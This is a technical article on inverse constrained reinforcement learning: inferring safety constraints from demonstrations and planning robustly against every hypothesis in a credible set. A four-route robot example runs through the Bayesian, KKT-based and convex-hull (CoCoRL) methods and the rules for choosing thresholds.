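# Planning to satisfy every constraint in a credible set of inferred constraints

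## What it means to satisfy every plausible constraint

Constraint inference uses examples of acceptable behaviour to work out which limits an agent has to respect. For example, a person drives a car or steers a robot arm around a kitchen, and a program searches for rules that would explain why the person avoided a shorter path. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews these methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which an agent improves its behaviour by pursuing a numerical reward.

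Demonstrations seldom show exactly which constraints the demonstrator was following. A driver who never uses a certain road may be obeying a ban, or may simply have had no errand there. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) note that an infinite set of constraints can often explain the same demonstration. A program could act on the most likely candidate, but it is more cautious to keep every candidate that the evidence leaves plausible and accept only behaviour that satisfies all of them.

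### States, policies and costs

The standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each step, a probability distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities, together called the dynamics, give the probability of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

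The usual way to add up rewards over time is to multiply a reward t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. The expected discounted reward of a policy π is written J_r(π).

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), each step carries a cost as well as a reward, and the expected discounted total of the costs has to stay within a budget. There may be several kinds of cost, each with its own budget. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a policy feasible when it keeps every total within its budget. The agent must find the feasible policy with the most reward. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state, but in some CMDPs every optimal policy randomises.

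One further object does a lot of work later. The occupancy measure μ_π(s,a) is the expected discounted frequency with which the policy π takes action a in state s. To compute it, count every time the agent takes a in s, weight a count at step t by γ^t, and average over runs. Reward and cost then become plain weighted sums:

J_r(π) = Σ μ_π(s,a) r(s,a)  and  J_c(π) = Σ μ_π(s,a) c(s,a),

with the sums running over all states and actions. Both totals are therefore linear in the occupancy measure, although they can be awkward functions of the policy itself. Some authors multiply the measure by 1 − γ so that its entries add up to one; budgets then shrink by the same factor.

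A constraint hypothesis is one complete candidate for the true constraint, which the agent does not know. It can be a cost function with its budget or a set of forbidden states and actions. The posterior is the probability distribution over these hypotheses given the data. *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar, infers such a distribution from demonstrated trajectories. A credible set, written C, is either a set of hypotheses whose total posterior probability reaches a stated level, such as 95%, or the set of all hypotheses whose probability exceeds a threshold.

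### Four routes and five hypotheses

Suppose a robot must cross a site by one of four routes. Middle earns a reward of 10, North 8, South 7 and the Long way 3. Demonstrations have ruled out all but five hypotheses about which routes are closed to the robot.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Middle (10) | North (8) | South (7) | Long way (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1: nothing forbidden | 0.50 | open | open | open | open |
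| h2: Middle forbidden | 0.30 | closed | open | open | open |
| h3: North forbidden | 0.12 | open | closed | open | open |
| h4: South forbidden | 0.05 | open | open | closed | open |
| h5: all but the Long way forbidden | 0.03 | closed | closed | closed | open |
| Probability that the route is open | | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The robot chooses once, at the start, so its occupancy measure is the probability that it takes each route. Under each hypothesis, a closed route has cost 1, an open route has cost 0, and the budget is 0.

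### One policy for every hypothesis

Let J_h(π) be the expected discounted cost of π under the cost function of hypothesis h, and b_h the budget that goes with it. The cautious program is then:

maximise J_r(π), subject to J_h(π) ≤ b_h for every h in C.

A policy that meets all these conditions is robustly feasible. The same policy has to work under every hypothesis, because the planner commits to it before finding out which is true. A robot that cannot tell h1 from h2 cannot follow the plan "Middle if h1 holds, North if h2 holds".

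The whole list of conditions can be folded into one:

max over h in C of ( J_h(π) − b_h ) ≤ 0.

A policy π satisfies every constraint in the credible set exactly when the largest difference J_h(π) − b_h is at most zero, where J_h(π) is the policy's cost under hypothesis h and b_h is that hypothesis's budget. If the credible set is infinite, the maximum may not exist, and the least upper bound replaces it. Each budget must be subtracted before taking the maximum, because the largest cost may not be the one that exceeds its budget. For example, a policy that costs 5 under a hypothesis with budget 6 and 2 under another with budget 1 violates only the second constraint, even though its cost there is smaller.

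Combining constraints like this is common. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write seven kinds of safety constraint as a single function of the policy that must not exceed zero. For a constraint that has to hold at every time step, the function is a maximum over the steps. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, use a maximum over several cost functions with one shared budget.

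The program holds one hypothesis fixed for the whole run when it checks a constraint. Combining the hypotheses into a single pessimistic cost function, which assigns each state and action the highest cost under any hypothesis, is safe but stricter than the program requires. Suppose two hypotheses each have a budget of 1, and one assigns a cost of 1 to crossing a lawn while the other assigns a cost of 1 to crossing a car park. An undiscounted run that crosses each once has a total cost of 1 under either hypothesis, so it satisfies both. The pessimistic cost function gives the same run a total of 2 and rules it out, because it lets the worst case change from one state to the next, as if the lawn rule and the car-park rule were both true.

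### Prohibitions and budgets

When the budget is zero and costs are never negative, this difference disappears, because an expected total of zero means the agent almost surely never incurs a cost. Liu and colleagues call this a hard constraint. Satisfying every hypothesis then means avoiding everything that any hypothesis in C forbids, which is how the four routes work. If transitions are random, the agent must also avoid any action that could lead to a forbidden state.

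A positive budget makes a constraint soft. If h2 had a budget of 0.1 instead of 0, the robot could take Middle on one run in ten and still satisfy h2. Liu and colleagues point out that a soft constraint allows some runs to far exceed the budget, as long as they are rare enough to keep the average within it. That is probably what people want from a rule about energy use, but it would be an odd way to read a rule about hitting pedestrians.

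A limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state falls between the two, and people easily confuse it with a budget on time spent there. A policy that enters an unsafe state on one run in a hundred and then stays for 50 steps has a 0.01 probability of entering, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. Limiting the probability therefore doesn't limit the expected number of unsafe steps to the same value, but limiting the expected number does limit the probability, because the probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of them. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to turn a permitted probability δ into a budget. Over T + 1 steps, it assigns 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T+1) to each safe step, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, the total is the number of unsafe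 steps minus δ, so a policy within budget enters an unsafe state with probability at most δ. With a discount factor below 1, that probability can slightly exceed δ.

A constraint hypothesis has to specify what kind of limit the constraint is. A prohibition on stepping on the lawn and a budget of two steps on it are separate hypotheses, and they can permit very different policies.

### Uncertain costs and uncertain transitions

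The name "robust CMDP" usually refers to a different problem. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) takes the worst case of both the return and the constraint cost over a set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) does the same with several constraints, and *Fuz-RL* (2026) allows any transition model within a fixed distance of a nominal one. In all three, the agent knows the cost functions but not the dynamics. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately leaves reward uncertainty out of its robust model, on the grounds that the transitions are the main technical challenge.

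With inferred constraints, the uncertainty is about the constraints rather than the dynamics. The robot may have an excellent map and good motors and still not know which routes it is allowed to use. Kitamura and colleagues use the term "cost-robust MDP" for a problem in which only the cost functions are uncertain, so the program above is a cost-robust problem when the dynamics are known.

Uncertain costs and uncertain dynamics differ in how they affect a policy's occupancy measure. With known dynamics, a policy has the same occupancy measure whichever constraint is true. Each hypothesis assigns different costs to the same visits, so it contributes one linear inequality. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes its reward-robust problem in the same way, as a fixed occupancy measure multiplied by an uncertain reward. With uncertain dynamics, the same policy can lead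 to different places under different transition models. A robot that sets out on North may find the bridge down and end up on Middle. Each candidate model then gives the policy a different occupancy measure. Whether the inequalities all share one occupancy measure determines whether strong duality holds, meaning that the constrained problem has the same optimal value as its Lagrangian dual, which replaces the constraints with penalties for violating them. When costs and dynamics are both uncertain, the harder case of uncertain dynamics applies.

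### Three plans and what they guarantee

In the four-route example, a planner that acts only on the most likely hypothesis, h1, takes Middle for a reward of 10. But there is a 0.33 chance that Middle is closed, which is a large risk to ignore if the closure is due to a gas main.

A planner could instead average over the posterior, replacing the five cost functions with their weighted mean. For a given route, that mean is the probability that the route is closed, which is 0.33 for Middle, 0.15 for North, 0.08 for South and 0 for the Long way. Someone then has to decide how much of this probability to tolerate. At a tolerance of 0.20, the best single route is North, with a reward of 8. A robot that may randomise can raise the expected reward to about 8.56 by taking Middle about 28% of the time and North the rest. At a tolerance of zero, only the Long way is allowed. The weakness of averaging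 is that it accepts the North plan because North is open under more likely hypotheses, even though the plan breaks the rule on every run if h3 is true.

The Long way is the only route that satisfies all five hypotheses, and it earns a reward of 3. If h1 is true, which has probability one half, the robot gives up 7 of the 10 it could have earned. This loss from guarding against hypotheses that may be false is called conservatism. Here it comes from the hypotheses in combination, because h2, h3 and h4 each close only one route, but a policy that respects all three has to behave as if h5 were true, and h5 has a probability of 0.03.

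What the robot gets in return is easy to state. If the true constraint is in C, a robustly feasible policy satisfies it, by construction. So

probability that π satisfies the true constraint, given the data ≥ posterior mass of C.

Chou and colleagues define the probability that a plan is safe as the total posterior mass of all the constraints it satisfies. The left-hand side can therefore be larger, because a policy may also satisfy hypotheses outside C. For example, when C = {h1, h2}, with a mass of 0.80, the best robustly feasible route is North. North is also open under h4, so its probability of being safe is 0.85. When C contains only h1, the guaranteed probability is 0.50 and the actual probability is 0.67.

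Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, prove a guarantee of the same form for uncertain transitions. In their guarantee, the data are fixed and the unknown quantity is random. A figure of 0.95 therefore means that, given these demonstrations and this prior, the true constraint lies in C with probability 0.95. A frequentist guarantee would instead mean that, for a fixed true constraint, the method succeeds on 95% of fresh sets of demonstrations. Petrik and Russell also explain that sets of this kind tend to be too cautious because the guarantee covers all policies at once, while the planner needs it only for the policy it will use.

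The guarantee also doesn't ensure that a robustly feasible policy exists. If C contained a sixth hypothesis that closed the Long way, the robot would have no permitted route, and the program would have no solution unless the robot could also stay where it is. Chou and colleagues regard this as the normal case outside the laboratory. Their earlier paper, *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020), extracts the states that are safe under every constraint consistent with the demonstrations. They later observed that in a cluttered home this region can be tiny or disconnected, with no path through it from start to goal.

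The guarantee also covers only the constraints that somebody thought to list. Suppose the site's real rule closes the Long way after dark, and none of the five hypotheses includes that rule. The plan that satisfies all five breaks the real rule every night, but its computed probability of satisfying the true constraint is still 1.

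## Getting the plausible constraints from demonstrations

Most constraint-inference methods start from recordings of someone doing the task correctly. The hard part is deciding whether the demonstrator avoided a place because of a constraint or for some other reason, as with the driver who never uses a certain road.

### Forbidden or merely unattractive

Suppose somebody who knows the rules of the site steers the robot across it by North. North must be open. Middle is worth 10 and North only 8, so the demonstrator either chose poorly or wasn't allowed to use Middle. The trip is therefore good evidence about Middle. South and the Long way are worth less than North, so a sensible person would avoid them even if no rule forbade them, and the trip provides almost no evidence about the Long way.

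Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, formalise this reasoning by defining the set of cost functions that would make the expert's behaviour optimal, given a known reward function. An action that the expert takes must have the same expected future cost as the expert's policy. An action that the expert never takes must have a higher expected future cost than the policy if it would have earned more reward, and is given no extra cost otherwise.

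That last rule is a convention, because the data give no evidence about such actions. Yue and colleagues look for the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour, which after a trip by North closes Middle and leaves South open. This is harmless while the robot repeats the same task, but if South has a reward of 12 in a later task, the robot will take it without any evidence that this is allowed. A planner meant to satisfy every plausible constraint has to keep hypotheses such as h4, which forbid actions that nobody wanted to take.

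The reasoning also depends on knowing the rewards. If Middle is muddy and worth only 5 to the demonstrator, the rewards alone can explain a trip by North, without any rule. Scobee and Sastry (2019) addressed this in one example in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by fitting a reward function to recordings of people walking through an empty space, then using it to detect an obstacle from later walks through the same space. This requires recordings from before the constraint existed, which are probably rare.

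Learning a single reward function with low values in the avoided places, instead of separating the two explanations, can fail. Lindner and colleagues show this with an example that has one state and two actions, where only the present step counts. Each action has its own kind of cost, equal to 1, and each kind of cost has a budget of one half. The only feasible policy is to choose each action with probability one half. A reward function that makes this policy optimal has to value both actions equally, so it also makes always taking the same action optimal, which breaks a constraint.

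A penalty also transfers badly between tasks, which *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) raises as an objection to this approach. A penalty of 3 keeps the robot off Middle when the reward is 10 for Middle and 8 for North. If the reward for Middle rises to 12, the robot takes Middle despite the penalty.

### Bayesian inference with a noisily rational demonstrator

Bayesian methods need a likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed behaviour under each hypothesis. Scobee and Sastry take theirs from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring rewards from behaviour. It assumes a demonstrator who is noisily rational: better trajectories are more likely, but worse ones still happen. For a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ), the likelihood under hypothesis h is

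P(ξ | h) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z_h if h allows ξ, and 0 otherwise,

where Z_h is the sum of exp(β R(ξ′)) over all the trajectories ξ′ that h allows. The number β describes how closely the demonstrator pursues reward. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random among the allowed trajectories, and as β grows the choice settles on the best of them. For several independent demonstrations, the likelihoods multiply. Bayes' rule then multiplies the result by the prior probability of h and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

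Because of the zero in this formula, a single trip through a place eliminates every hypothesis that closes it, however probable that hypothesis was. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the method cannot learn a constraint unless every demonstration respects it perfectly. If one careless driver cuts across the lawn, for example, the method permanently rules out a constraint against driving there.

The normaliser Z_h accounts for the evidence from what the demonstrator did not do. A hypothesis that forbids more has a smaller Z_h, so it gives a higher probability to each option it still allows. Let p be the probability that an unconstrained demonstrator would choose something h forbids. Each demonstration that h allows then multiplies the odds of h, relative to "nothing forbidden", by 1/(1 − p).

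With β = 1 in the four-route example, an unconstrained demonstrator takes Middle with probability 0.84, so each trip by another route multiplies the odds that Middle is closed by about 6.4. The factor is only 1.04 for South and 1.0008 for the Long way, so doubling the odds that the Long way is closed would take about 900 trips by other routes. Evidence that an unattractive route is closed builds up, but too slowly to be practical.

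Under h1, the probability of one further trip by North is e⁸/(e¹⁰ + e⁸ + e⁷ + e³), or about 0.114. Under h2, the term for Middle disappears from the denominator and the probability rises to 0.727.

| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of a trip by North | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1: nothing forbidden | 0.50 | 0.114 | 0.057 | 0.203 |
| h2: Middle forbidden | 0.30 | 0.727 | 0.218 | 0.776 |
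| h3: North forbidden | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h4: South forbidden | 0.05 | 0.119 | 0.006 | 0.021 |
| h5: all but the Long way forbidden | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.281, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. North satisfies all three remaining hypotheses, so the reward of the best robustly feasible policy rises from 3 to 8.

The improvement comes entirely from ruling out h3 and h5, whose probabilities fell to zero. The large shift in probability from h1 to h2 makes no difference, because the policy has to satisfy both. The robust policy here therefore doesn't depend on β, which is useful because β is usually a guess. The same trip leaves h2 with a probability of 0.41 at β = 0 and more than 0.99 at β = 3, but it rules out h3 and h5 in both cases. β matters once the planner discards hypotheses for being improbable.

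The formula needs adjusting when transitions are random. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the maximum-entropy principle in this form holds only for deterministic dynamics. The formula scores whole trajectories by their reward, so it treats a lucky outcome as though the demonstrator had chosen it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) instead models the choice of actions, based on their expected reward. In this model, a demonstration still immediately eliminates any constraint set it conflicts with.

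The number of hypotheses is the other practical problem. On a grid of 100 cells, any of which might be forbidden, there are 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, or about 10³⁰, so a program has to sample from the posterior or approximate it. In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) infer a posterior from partial trajectories or even disconnected state-action pairs, allowing for suboptimal demonstrations and random transitions. They suggest robust policy optimisation as one use for the posterior. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) ask people to rank groups of demonstrations. Their method can handle violations of differing severity and avoids computing a new policy at every iteration.

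Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that earlier Bayesian methods inferred a posterior over constraints but returned only its mean, which may be laxer than the true constraint. They replace the mean with a low quantile. For each trajectory, their method keeps a beta distribution over how acceptable the trajectory is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a user wants 90% confidence, the method returns the 10th percentile, which the true acceptability exceeds with probability 0.9. A beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1 has a mean of 0.90 and a 10th percentile of 0.77. With parameters 90 and 10, the mean is the same but the 10th percentile rises to 0.86, so the constraint loosens as evidence accumulates.

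This is similar to a credible set but weaker, because the 90% applies to each trajectory separately. The probability that the learned constraint is strict enough everywhere at once can be much lower.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of summary matters, though with uncertain rewards instead of constraints. After one demonstration in a small grid, the reward of one tile remains unknown. A plan based on the mean reward goes through that tile, because that route has an estimated value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for the way around. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the 8.0 to 2.7, and the plan goes around.

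### Keeping every constraint that could make the demonstration optimal

Chou and colleagues start by testing whether the demonstration would have been locally optimal if each candidate constraint were the true one, meaning that no small change to the trajectory would have improved it. They keep every candidate that passes.

The test uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a locally best solution of a constrained problem has to meet under mild assumptions. Each inequality constraint gets a number called a multiplier, which measures how hard the constraint pushes on the solution. The conditions require that

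- the trajectory obeys every constraint;
- no multiplier is negative;
- a multiplier is above zero only where the trajectory touches the edge of its constraint;
- the pull of the objective, given by its gradient, exactly balances the pushes from the constraints.

Suppose a driver wants to park at position 3, with cost (x − 3)², on a street where an unknown rule forbids going beyond θ. If the driver stops at 1, the gradient of the cost is −4, and a multiplier of 4 is needed to balance it. A nonzero multiplier means the car is at the limit, so θ must be exactly 1. If the driver stops at 3, the gradient and the multiplier are both zero, so θ could be any value from 3 upwards.

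Let θ now stand for all the parameters of the unknown constraint, such as the corners of an obstacle, and write g(x,θ) ≤ 0 when x is safe under θ. The consistent set F contains every θ for which some choice of multipliers meets the KKT conditions of all the demonstrations. The guaranteed-safe set is then

G = the set of all x with g(x,θ) ≤ 0 for every θ in F.

The guaranteed-safe set G is the intersection of the safe regions of all the surviving hypotheses. For the driver who stopped at 3, G contains every position up to 3. Chou and colleagues similarly define a guaranteed-unsafe set as the points that are unsafe under every surviving θ. Much of the space can lie in neither set. For example, a path that runs along the near side of a box-shaped obstacle shows where that side is, but the box could extend any distance behind it.

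The values of θ can't be checked one at a time because there are infinitely many. Chou and colleagues assume that the unsafe region is a union of boxes and prove that F is then also a union of boxes, in parameter space. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the largest box of parameters throughout which the KKT conditions hold, stores it and removes it from the search, until nothing remains. They prove that the search ends after finitely many rounds and that the stored boxes then cover all of F. Cautious planning requires full coverage because a missed θ might be the true one, while an extra θ only reduces reward.

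To turn the set into a posterior, they assume that a demonstration is equally likely under every θ that makes it locally optimal. The update then removes every θ that is inconsistent with the demonstration and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

Assuming only local optimality makes a large difference in the four-route example. Suppose the routes are separate corridors and the demonstrator took the smoothest line through North. No small change improves that trip, so it is locally optimal under h1, even though Middle has a higher reward. The update removes h3 and h5 and leaves h1, h2 and h4 with probabilities 0.588, 0.353 and 0.059. If the planner knew instead that the demonstrator always takes the best open route on the whole site, only h2 would remain. The robust policy is North in both cases, as it was with the noisily rational demonstrator. But the most probable hypothesis is h1 under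 local optimality and h2 under global optimality, and the trip doesn't show which assumption is right.

### The convex hull of safe demonstrations

Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), a method by Lindner and colleagues, requires less of the demonstrators. They have to be safe, but they don't have to be good at the task, and their goals can be unknown.

CoCoRL represents each policy by its feature expectations. A feature is a number assigned to each state-action pair, such as 1 for a step on the lawn and 0 elsewhere, and its expectation is the expected discounted total over a run. Lindner and colleagues assume that every cost function is a weighted sum of known features. With finitely many states and actions, this assumption rules out no cost function, because each state-action pair can have its own feature that is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. The expectations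 of these features are the entries of the occupancy measure.

The convex hull of the demonstrations is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are non-negative and add up to one. Theorem 1 states that every policy whose feature expectations lie in the hull is safe. The proof takes one line. If π averages the demonstrated policies π_i with weights w_i, then for each true cost function c with budget b

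J_c(π) = Σ w_i J_c(π_i) ≤ Σ w_i b = b.

The planner requires only that costs are linear in the features and that every demonstrator stayed within budget. It does not have to learn c or b.

Suppose policies have two features, where x is the expected number of times a policy crosses a lawn and y is the expected number of times it crosses a car park. One demonstrated policy avoids both and is at (0,0), another crosses only the lawn, once, and is at (1,0), and a third crosses only the car park, once, and is at (0,1). Their convex hull is the triangle with these points as corners. A policy at (0.4,0.4) must be safe because it is inside the triangle, as the weighted average of the three points with weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

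A policy at (0.6, 0.6) lies outside the triangle. It is acceptable if the true rules are x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1, but not if the true rule is x + y ≤ 1, because its coordinates sum to 1.2. The three demonstrations fit both sets of rules equally well.

Corollary 1 extends this to every policy outside the hull: for each one, there are reward and cost functions under which all the demonstrations are optimal and the policy breaks a constraint. The true constraints could be the sides of the hull, which every demonstration satisfies and any policy outside violates. The rewards are unknown, so the demonstrators may have been indifferent between all permitted policies, which would make every demonstration optimal. Any set larger than the hull therefore includes a policy that might be unsafe, and no method can rule that out from the same information.

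CoCoRL is closely connected to the cautious program. A closed convex hull is the intersection of all the half-spaces that contain it, and each half-space is one linear constraint that the demonstrations satisfy. CoCoRL in effect puts every such constraint into the credible set, with no prior for ruling any out as implausible, and finds the policies that satisfy them all without listing them. Theorem 2 converts the result back into a CMDP by turning each side of the hull into a cost function with a budget.

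The "no larger set" claim assumes that nothing is known about the constraints beyond the demonstrations. Without the demonstration at (0,0), the hull shrinks to the line segment between (1,0) and (0,1). CoCoRL can then no longer certify a robot that keeps off both the lawn and the car park, because the remaining demonstrations are consistent with a rule requiring at least one crossing. Knowing that crossings can only add to the cost would be enough to certify that robot. A little background knowledge like this may help more than many extra demonstrations.

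In the four-route example, suppose the recordings contain trips by the Long way and by North. The hull consists of all mixtures of the two, and the best of them is North, with a reward of 8. Middle and South stay outside the hull until a demonstrator uses them. The hull can grow to contain the best safe policy only if the demonstrators want different things. Lindner and colleagues prove that the lost reward tends to zero when the demonstrators are optimal, or noisily rational, for rewards drawn from the same distribution as the robot's later tasks.

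In practice, a program estimates the feature expectations from a limited number of runs, which weakens the guarantee. Policies in the estimated hull are unlikely to exceed a budget by more than a small margin ε, and the number of runs needed to ensure this grows with 1/ε².

### What each construction assumes

| | Noisily rational likelihood | KKT-consistent set | CoCoRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | Obeys the constraint, prefers higher reward | Obeys the constraint, approximately locally optimal | Obeys the constraint |
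| Dynamics | Known, and deterministic in the basic form | Known, deterministic and differentiable | Not needed to build the hull |
| Rewards | Known | Known, or known up to some parameters | Unknown |
| Constraints | Any set of forbidden states and actions | A known shape with unknown parameters | Linear in known features |
| Result | Posterior over hypotheses | Set of parameters, or a posterior over them | Set of safe policies |

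All three methods assume that the demonstrators obeyed the constraints, and a demonstration that violates a constraint can damage the results of each method. In CoCoRL, a single unsafe demonstration extends the hull to include unsafe policies, and Theorem 1 no longer applies.

Recent work has relaxed the other assumptions one at a time. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) keeps the noisily rational likelihood but sorts the experts into groups, each with its own weights on several objectives. One group may care about speed and another about comfort, but all groups obey the same hard constraints. This helps distinguish preferences from constraints, since a place that only one group avoids is more likely to be a matter of preference.

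Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, learn a constraint without needing to know its shape in advance. They use the KKT conditions to find the points where a demonstration touches the unknown boundary, and the direction of the boundary there. They fit a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to these data and draw several plausible constraint functions from it. For each function, the algorithm looks for the point on its boundary where the uncertainty is greatest. It then chooses a start and a goal so that the next demonstration is likely to touch the true boundary near that point. Qiu and colleagues use the sampled functions to request demonstrations, but a planner could also treat them as a finite credible set. The method still needs known dynamics and a known objective.

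*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) does not require known dynamics. It fits a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations and uses it to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward. Because the demonstrator passed these up, the method treats them as examples of what the constraint forbids, which avoids unsafe runs on a real robot. However, the method returns a single neural network, so a planner meant to guard against the other constraints that fit the demonstrations would have to recover that uncertainty some other way.

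*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) addresses unvisited states more directly. It treats the demonstrated state-action pairs as safe and trains the agent to assign lower values, in expectation, to actions in undemonstrated states, because those states may be unsafe. This is closer to the caution of CoCoRL than to the minimal explanations of Yue and colleagues, but it produces action values and a policy rather than an explicit set of hypotheses.

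A more basic difficulty is that the learned constraint depends on the demonstrator's dynamics. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that inverse constraint learning generally recovers the backward reachable tube rather than just the set of failure states, such as the positions inside a wall. The tube also contains the states from which failure has become unavoidable. A car doing 100 km/h five metres from a wall hasn't hit it yet but can't stop in time, so a competent demonstrator will never be in that state. The tube is the right set to avoid for the demonstrator's own car, but it depends on that car's brakes, so the same learned constraint is too strict for a car that stops faster and too lax for a loaded lorry.

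## Choosing which constraints to enforce

Once the demonstrations have produced a posterior, someone has to decide how improbable a constraint must be before the robot may ignore it. In the four-route example, the reward can range from 3 to 10 depending on this decision alone. The probabilities here are from before the extra trip by North.

### Five ways to choose the set

The simplest rule is an absolute threshold: keep every hypothesis whose posterior probability is at least τ and drop the rest.

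| Threshold τ | Hypotheses kept | Their total probability | Best route | Reward | Probability that the route is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | h1 | 0.50 | Middle | 10 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | h1, h2 | 0.80 | North | 8 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | h1, h2, h3 | 0.92 | South | 7 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | h1, h2, h3, h4 | 0.97 | Long way | 3 | 1.00 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.10 reduces reward by 1 unit and raises the probability of obeying the true rule from 0.85 to 0.92. Lowering it again to 0.05 reduces reward by 4 more units for a similar gain in probability. The thresholds alone don't show this tradeoff, so it is better to compute the whole table and then pick a row than to start from a customary value such as 0.05.

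An absolute threshold limits the probability of each discarded hypothesis but not their total. A thousand hypotheses with a probability of 0.0005 each make up half of the posterior, and a threshold of 0.001 drops them all. A high threshold can also leave the credible set empty. At τ = 0.60, none of the five hypotheses qualifies, so the program has no constraints to check and picks Middle. A planner should treat an empty set as an error.

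A relative threshold can't produce an empty set, because it keeps every hypothesis that is at least α times as probable as the likeliest one. With α = 0.2, the cutoff in the example is 0.10 and the robot takes South. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a variant to decide which theories of the world to use in a safety check. They keep a theory if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all likelier ones. For the five hypotheses these fractions are 1, 0.38, 0.13, 0.05 and 0.03, so α = 0.2 keeps only h1 and h2, and the robot takes North.

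Bengio and colleagues also show that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set however much data arrives. If the probabilities in the example are used as the prior for further demonstrations, and h3 is true, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.006, which is so low that all five hypotheses stay in the set.

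A third rule sets a threshold on total probability instead. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and adds them from the top until their total exceeds a chosen β. On a finite list, this keeps the fewest hypotheses whose total exceeds β. With β = 0.90, the robot keeps h1, h2 and h3 and takes South. With β = 0.95, it adds h4 and takes the Long way.

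When costs can take any value, it is natural to build the set around the posterior mean. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, give a short recipe for uncertain transition probabilities, which works for cost functions too:

- draw samples from the posterior and average them;
- measure each sample's distance from the average;
- sort the distances, and use the one that 95% of the samples do not exceed as the radius.

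The distance measure determines whether the set is a ball, a box or an ellipsoid. This method suits constraints on energy or wear, but not prohibitions. With a budget of zero, the average of the five hypotheses rules out every route except the Long way, even when the set's radius is zero.

The most cautious choice is to enforce the full support, meaning every hypothesis with a probability above zero. In the example, this leaves only the Long way. Chou and colleagues found this choice unworkable in a cluttered home. It also keeps implausible constraints on routes that nobody wants to use, because no demonstration is likely to contradict them.

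### How the wording of the hypotheses changes the set

The planner compares each hypothesis with the threshold separately, so the result depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. Suppose an engineer replaces h3, which closes North, with three versions that close it at slightly different distances from a gas main, each with probability 0.04. Before the change, at τ = 0.10, the planner kept h3 and took South. Afterwards, it drops all three versions and takes North, although the probability that North is closed is still 0.15.

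Large hypothesis spaces have this problem from the start. If 20 cells of a grid are each independently forbidden with probability one half, there are about a million hypotheses, each with a probability of about one in a million. Any reasonable threshold would exclude them all.

Relative thresholds can also err in the other direction. Suppose h1 is split into ten versions, each with probability 0.05. The most likely hypothesis is then h2, at 0.30, and with α = 0.15 the threshold falls from 0.075 to 0.045. This is low enough to admit h4, which forces the robot to take the Long way. Duplicates also tighten the condition that Bengio and colleagues derive. If the true theory comes in three equal versions, each has a third of the prior probability, so α has to be a third as large.

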